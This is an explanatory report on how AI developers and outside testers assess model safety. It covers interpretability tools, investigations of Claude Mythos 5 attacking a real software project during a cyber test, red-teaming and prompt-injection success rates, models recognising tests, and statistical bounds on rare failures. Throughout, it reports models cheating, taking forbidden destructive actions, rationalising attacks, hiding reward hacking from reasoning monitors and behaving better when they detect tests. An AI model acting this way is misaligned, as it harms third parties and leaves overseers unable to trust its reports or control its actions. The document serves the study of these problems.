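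Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description is judged by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The paper also reports that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

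The second finding is easier to trust because researchers could check it against the training data, while the first has no such independent check. An activation can be rebuilt accurately from a description even if some of its statements are wrong, as long as the description contains enough information.

Evidence from model internals informed Anthropic's discussion of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 but did not decide it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. This makes the behaviour look worse, because it is harder to attribute to ignorance. Anthropic nevertheless released the closely related Claude Fable 5 for general use. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5's internal representations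 seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. It had seen only modest effects on behaviour and described this as a trend to watch closely.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes little compute and turns the activations in a model's middle layers into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

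To produce its next word, a transformer multiplies the activations in its last layer by a fixed table of weights, which gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this table directly to the activations in a middle layer. The results are often unreadable in earlier layers, and Gurnee and colleagues think this is because layers represent the same information differently. The Jacobian lens therefore converts the middle layer's activations into the form the last layer uses, then applies the table.

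To build the translation, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each middle-layer activation would change the last layer, both at the current word and at all later ones. They average the answers over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h with the subscript "final" is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position t′, and 𝔼 means the average. The reading for an activation h is then

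$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

where W_U is the model's own table of word scores, "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

In any one text, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts removes most of these effects and leaves the words that the activation tends to promote. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the reply.

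To check the readings, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns that the lens identifies. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so it does use those patterns. The researchers also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. The readings included "reward" and "bias" for a model that exploited biases in its automatic scorer, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that tended to write malicious code.

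If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to express, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. To test this, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted tasks, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the readings, and removing the corresponding patterns undid most of the improvement.

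The lens also supports the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, using a different method. During alignment tests, its readings sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those patterns could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. But both results come from the same company, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, one attempt to check the method outside Anthropic, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two sizes of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. This casts doubt on the claim that the translation step is a general improvement, but it doesn't show that the J-lens fails on Claude, which is a far larger model.

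*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* is more favourable and calls the lens a straightforward upgrade, but it points out that the lens finds the quantities a model works with and reveals little about how the model computes them. An auditor who sees "trick" in the lens's output still has to find out whether the model is planning a trick or has noticed one in the text it is reading.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The lens cannot read most of the model's features, so a list without worrying words is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

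### Two investigations of one attack

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. The model had written that its human targets were simulated. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure when the model had recognized that its actions were real. Better information might have prevented the attack if the model mistook the project for a simulation, but if it recognized that the project was real and attacked anyway, the fault was more likely in its training.

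Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute by replaying the event, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with invented replies to its commands so that it could do no harm. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

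After about four additions, the model said in most of its direct answers that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Correcting the factual mistake changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a simple mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

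The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument among the model's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it continue. Careless errors would probably have supported the opposite conclusion some of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

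The researchers are less certain about that motive than about the inconsistency between answers and actions. Their evidence is the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the answers and reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The researchers also lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to trace the cause.

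Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test, with a close study of the most serious one. A developer can in principle investigate further than an outsider because it has the model's weights. Even if it did not save the activations during the test, it can reproduce them almost exactly by running the same text through the same weights.

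For example, a developer could check whether features for fiction were active when the model wrote that the maintainer was simulated. If they were not, the statement would look more like an excuse than a belief. This would be weak evidence on its own, because researchers found many patterns in Sonnet 4.5 related to fiction and tests, and only some affected behaviour. Changing those features and replaying the event would be a better test. The June finding that Mythos 5 recognises its transgressions makes an honest mistake less plausible, but it came from other tasks, so it cannot show what the model represented during this one.

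The two organisations agree that newer models attacked much less often. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested.

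The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was designed for this kind of disagreement. If researchers suppressed Opus 5.5's recognition of tests and it still did not attack, Anthropic's explanation would become more likely. If the attacks returned, the institute's doubt would be justified, provided that random disturbances of the same strength did not also bring them back.

### Searching transcripts for other incidents

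Anthropic searched transcripts, the records of what its models had done, to find out how often such events had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

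A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

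Transcripts are good evidence of what a model did, and people can search them on a far larger scale than any detailed study of internals has reached. They are less reliable for judging whether the model's stated reasons are sound. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

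## Behavioural testing and the problem of models that recognise tests

Most of the evidence developers use to decide whether to release a model comes from behavioural evaluations, which assess the model's outputs and actions, not its internal workings. Different tests measure what a model can do, what an attacker can make it do, and what it tends to do without an attacker.

### How testers measure a dangerous capability

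Testers begin with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could help cause serious harm. In one common scenario, a person with little scientific training uses a chatbot's advice to produce a known pathogen. The testers divide the scenario into steps and ask where such a person would get stuck without help. If the hardest step is working out why a laboratory procedure failed, they try to measure how well the model can do this.

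Testers cannot have a model carry out a real dangerous task, so they write proxy tasks that need similar skills, such as finding the fault in a harmless experiment. They then try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They may give it search tools, more time and several attempts, or use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Without elicitation, a low score may only mean that the model refused or that the prompt was badly written.

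The testers should also set a threshold, the score at which the developer has to act, before they see any results. It should include a margin for abilities the tests may have missed. Suppose experts think that a model would give the novice real help if it solved 60 per cent of the tasks, and that a determined user could get 15 points more out of it than the testers did. The threshold should then be 45 per cent. Nobody has an exact method for choosing the margin, so it is a matter of judgement.

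Developers' reports broadly follow this plan. The cybersecurity chapter of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, covers threat models, capability levels, elicitation and independent outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI adds safeguards for both areas. The card places none of the models at that level for AI self-improvement, a judgement that is harder to support because it requires evidence that the models lack that level of capability.

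METR (2026) ran one such test on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, before its release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. A long horizon matters for safety because a model that can finish long projects alone could also carry out a long attack or do AI research without supervision. METR's suite contains 228 tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a "railfree" version.

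The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, which includes exploiting bugs in the test environment. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. According to the technology news site eWEEK (2026), the time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

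Neither number is a good estimate of what the model can do. In the lower one, every task on which the model cheated counts as a failure, although it might have solved some of them honestly. In the higher one, those tasks count as successes, although the model did not do the work. The cheating still matters to a reviewer who worries about cyberattacks, because finding a hidden answer in a computer system is a relevant skill.

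### Attacks and temptations

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They choose an outcome that should never happen, such as an email assistant sending a customer's data to a stranger, and try many ways to cause it. The developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and the red team tries again. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

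These attacks rarely succeed, but attackers can make many of them. In a 2025 competition that Andy Zou and colleagues organised with the security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Newer models resist them better. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. The article does not give the number of attacks.

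If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through is about 50 per cent when p = 0.007 and almost 100 per cent when p = 0.085. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, but if all the successes come from one trick, the developer may be able to block it.

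Human red-teamers are too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before a wide release. The company says it built the attacking model partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

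A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to trick it. Testers set up a task in which misbehaviour would help, decide beforehand what counts as misbehaviour, and run the task many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists tests of whether models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. The UK AI Security Institute's 100 simulated scenarios after the Mythos 5 attack also formed a propensity test.

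### What a pass and a failure are worth

A working exploit proves that the model can write one, provided the testers check that it did not copy the answer. Repeated runs give a good estimate of how often a model fails on a defined set of tasks under fixed conditions. Testers can conclude that Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Claude Opus 5 in the institute's scenarios without a theory of how either model works.

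A model may pass a test because it is unable or unwilling to do the harmful thing. It may also pass because the testers chose the wrong tasks or prompted it badly, or because it recognised the test. Barez and colleagues argue that red-teaming is not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. A longer series of passes rules out luck but not these explanations, which affect every run in the same way.

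Poor elicitation can greatly lower a score. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. With the test's official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played, and the other shortened the record when it grew too long. The same model scored 38.3 per cent while writing a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

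If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with an alarm threshold of 30 per cent, the model would have passed with the official software and failed with the two settings on. A 15-point margin would not have covered the difference between the two scores.

Some researchers worry about the opposite error. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also complain that a system card did not give the number of items in one of OpenAI's internal tests. They are right to distrust the best of many attempts when it is used as an advertisement, but safety testers need the best attempt because users will eventually find good settings too. The GPT-5.6 system card reports scores at several levels of reasoning effort,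 and if the score is still rising at the highest level, the testers have not found the model's limit.

The questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had leaked into models' training data, so a model could score well by remembering solutions. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

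Leaked questions make a model look more able than it is, which is the safer error in a dangerous-capability test. Tasks that reject correct answers make it look less able. If all of the broken 30 per cent rejected correct answers, a perfect programmer would score 70 per cent. Leaks do more damage to propensity tests, because a model that read about a test during training may have learned which behaviour the testers want to see.

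Capability tests can also saturate, which happens when a model gets nearly everything right. The score then shows only that the model is at least this capable, so the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is below a dangerous level. The developer has to write harder tasks or add the safeguards as a precaution.

### How often models recognise tests

Better tasks do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use by asking them to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5, and people reached 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat.

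*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model's aims match its developer's.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Testers therefore count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples in alignment tests, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The rate depends on the test scenarios, so figures from different companies are not comparable.

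The fall from 43 to 16 per cent could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised just as many but mentioned them less. Counting remarks cannot separate these explanations, but examining the model's activations might. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined activations in six models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. In all six, the activations in at least some layers distinguished tests from real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being tested.

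Models sometimes reason about how they will be scored rather than whether they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this can distort how researchers interpret behaviour. In an example from OpenAI, a model had to report survey results about power-seeking to a board. It reasoned that it should give whichever answer would be marked correct, because "we only care about grade for this conversation". It did not settle whether the scenario was a test or part of its training. Training rewards high scores, so a model could develop this habit without intending to deceive anyone.

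### Changing what a model is told about a test

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) investigates whether it does by comparing OpenAI's tests with real use. The study examined how agents on long tasks responded to a warning, restriction or other obstacle in the tests, then looked for comparable decisions in real use.

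Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in use, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct objective raised the scores substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 per cent of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but 18 per cent of the time when told that the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection.

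One plausible reason is that a warning can look like a prompt injection, since both are text that appears during a task and tells the agent to stop or do something else. A model that expects an injection may think it should ignore the warning. If so, the 18 per cent mostly measures a misunderstanding, and the 92 per cent may be too favourable, since users do not tell the agent beforehand that they are checking whether it respects warnings.

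This weakens the rule that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The rule still holds for abilities, because a model cannot write a working exploit through a misunderstanding. For tendencies, a failure proves that the model will misbehave in that setting, but the rate in real use may be lower or higher.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests Anthropic models on a honeypot, a task with an easy but forbidden shortcut planted in it. In some runs, the prompt began with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent.

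The findings of the two experiments may be compatible. Hsu and Arnesen's neutral statement mentioned only that there was a test, whereas peralice's line hinted at the test's purpose, and the models came from different companies. The work on Fable took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice then gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. It also misreported numbers from its own code. Its good record on honeypots may therefore come partly from recognising them. Anthropic found similar evidence in Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing test-related activations brought out some misbehaviour.

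Training against bad behaviour can make this problem worse. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a training method meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own aims. It significantly reduced this behaviour in tests but did not eliminate it. The models also became better at recognising the test environments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Written reasoning as evidence

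Much of what testers know about whether models recognise tests comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer or act. This reasoning often helps to explain a result. If a model gives a wrong answer, for example, its reasoning may include a plan to do so deliberately. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the mistake was honest, because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down.

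Training can make this worse by accident. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run that was not part of any product. The scoring system penalised shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, and an error also gave it access to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

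Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. The penalty was the likely cause, because the model went on mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate in a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning.

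Monitoring only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

Developers can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but that may not be enough, because the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models already reveal less in their reasoning than earlier models did. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card for the OpenAI model of the same name, refers to "severe problems with monitorability".

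Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew that when it was released because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. Testers who relied on the model's written reasoning assumed, without checking, that it could not easily hide its thoughts.

The loss is gradual. Even at the end of Google's accidental run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them. But a developer cannot know this share without a separate way to detect shortcuts. Google could detect them from the solutions, but few tests of deception have a similar check.

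### More realistic tests

Testers can try to remove the artificial details that may let models recognise tests, for example by using real code instead of invented projects and avoiding convenient piles of incriminating files. This probably helps, but it is hard to know how much. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that the only way to be sure that a model treats a test like real use is to compare its behaviour in both. Data from real use do not exist for a model that nobody trusts yet. Probes and counts of remarks do not avoid the problem, because researchers need the same data to check that these measures work.

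Tests can also be only so realistic. A tester who wants to know whether a model would seize control of a power station cannot give it access to a real one, and a sufficiently capable model might take such a spectacular opportunity as a sign that it is fake.

Making a test more realistic also creates risks, so testers have to separate it more carefully from the outside world. In a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used test networks designed to mimic real ones. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models may have gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

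### Tests drawn from real use

Developers can also test a model on real user conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The researchers take conversations with a recent model, remove details that identify users, and keep the opening of each conversation fixed. The new model writes the next reply, and the researchers count how often it does something undesirable. Because the prompts come from real people, they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented prompts do, and the sample reflects what people commonly ask for.

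Testing a new model on records of an older model's use works best for a chatbot whose users will behave much as before. It is less informative about new abilities, because people did not ask the old model for things it could not do. It also works less well for agents, because the records do not contain the results of any new action the agent takes, so someone has to simulate them.

Real failures are another source of tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. The company found that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This evidence is valuable because it links test scores to behaviour in use, which most safety tests do not. However, these tests cannot cover failures that nobody has noticed, and repeatedly training a model on them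 may only teach it to pass them.

OpenAI now directly measures the gap between tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who search for misbehaviour.

### Outside testers

A developer that writes, runs and marks its own tests has an interest in the result. Outside testers can help, but tests drawn from real use are the hardest for them to repeat. OpenAI acknowledges that user conversations are private and that laboratories usually cannot share them, so often only the company that built the model has the most informative data.

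One remedy is to have outside evaluators work inside the AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The pilot checks the tests rather than the model, and it could reveal mistakes such as the misunderstood warnings.

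Developers usually attach conditions to outside evaluators' access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and still published the model's unusually high rate of cheating. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Independent testing addresses a developer's bias, but a model that can recognise its developer's tests may also recognise an outsider's.

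## What statistics can show about rare failures

A model that behaves the same in testing and in real use can still pass every test and fail later, because people use it far more often than anyone tests it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. When a model passes every test, statistics can give an upper limit on its failure rate, but that limit is often higher than people expect.

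### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all uses, and testers pick n uses at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

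$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, of 3 divided by the number of tests. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent, which is a fairly small increase for the added confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure among the tests raises the 3 to about 4.7.

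A failure rate of 0.0003 would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses. A result of 10,000 clean tests is compatible with that many failures and also with none. The testers would need three billion clean tests to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion uses.

The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, so it depends on how people use the procedure. If a model's true failure rate is 0.0003, about one in twenty runs of 10,000 tests will be clean, with no failures, by luck. A developer who tests twenty versions with this failure rate has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean run, and the bound means little if the developer publishes only that run. A model can also fail the test when its true failure rate is below the bound. At a rate of 0.0001, a third of the bound, only 37 per cent of runs are clean.

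### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this limit decades ago in systems such as flight controls, where the usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so after T failure-free hours the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is about 3/T. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

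*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the wait on one machine is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 machines running at once, the wait is still 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend until it reaches the target. They did this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the failure rate kept following that trend, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

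Redundancy can also make failures rarer, but it is hard to show by how much. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in 100,000, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures are unrelated, the system fails on one input in ten billion. But programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult, and nobody can show that the failures are unrelated without testing for joint failures, which takes as many tests as measuring the system's failure rate directly. The same is true of a language model and the monitor that watches it. If each fails in one case in a thousand, both fail in one case in a million only if the monitor does no worse on the cases where the model misbehaves.

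Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

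Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of language models can run many copies at once and much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same target in 1.3 years at ten inputs a second. Running three billion short prompts is expensive but possible. However, a person who spent one minute judging whether each answer is acceptable would need 25,000 years of full-time work. A program therefore has to do the scoring, and its mistakes affect the results.

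### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, but reviewers usually know more, such as how engineers built the system or how similar systems performed. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. For very rare failures, though, the answer depends on fine details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the few beliefs an expert can defend and taking the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

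Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about a failure probability without being certain of it. Say the expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. It is tempting to treat one in 100,000 as the failure rate, or to add a safety margin and call it one in 1,000. But the expert has said nothing about the other 1 per cent, which could include a system that fails every time. If δ is the expert's doubt and p₀ is the claimed rate, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is

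$$\delta + (1-\delta)\,p_0$$

With δ = 0.01 and p₀ = 0.00001, this is about one in 100, and almost all of it comes from the doubt δ rather than the claimed rate p₀.

Clean tests soon rule out a system that always fails. They combine best with a belief that the software may have no relevant faults at all, which is the subject of *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Xingyu Zhao. Let θ be the expert's confidence that the software is fault-free, and suppose that otherwise it fails at some unknown rate p. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next N uses is

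$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-p)^n\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The conservative choice is the p that makes this largest. With θ = 0.9 and 10,000 clean tests, the probability of a failure in the next 10,000 uses is at most 2.6 per cent. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put it at about 50 per cent after the same tests.

For the next ten million uses, the worst-case probability of a failure is 9.9 per cent. The failure rate p that produces this worst case is now about one in 1.4 million uses, which 10,000 tests would almost certainly not reveal but ten million uses almost certainly would. The expert began with a 10 per cent doubt, and the tests have barely reduced it. Prior evidence can therefore add a great deal to a claim about a period roughly as long as the testing, but a claim about a much longer period depends almost entirely on the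 prior.

For a small program, a proof or a thorough inspection might justify 90 per cent confidence that there are no faults. This could work for the sandbox around an AI agent, but it is much harder for the agent's model, since every large model is known to make many kinds of mistakes. A reviewer could still try to justify such confidence about one kind of failure, such as deliberate deception, using a search of the model's internals as the prior evidence. But Nanda's argument about empty searches implies that this search justifies high confidence only if researchers know how likely it was to find the mechanism if it existed. Zhao's thesis suggests that very conservative results can at least serve as a warning to engineers and regulators when someone makes a stronger claim based on looser reasoning.

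### How the assumptions fail for language models

All of these calculations depend on five assumptions, each doubtful for a language model: the tests resemble real use, the system stays the same, nobody is looking for failures, the scoring is right, and the tests are independent.

Users give models tasks that no tester thought of, and their requests change as they learn what a model can do. Even prompts copied from real conversations do not fully reproduce real use if the model detects that it is being tested. In either case, the statistical bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions of the test.

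The bound also applies only to the exact system tested, including the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions and the tools the model can use. Developers change these often. If testers find a failure and the developer fixes it, the count of clean tests restarts at zero, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Running 1,000 clean tests on each of ten versions therefore doesn't justify the bound that 10,000 clean tests on one version would.

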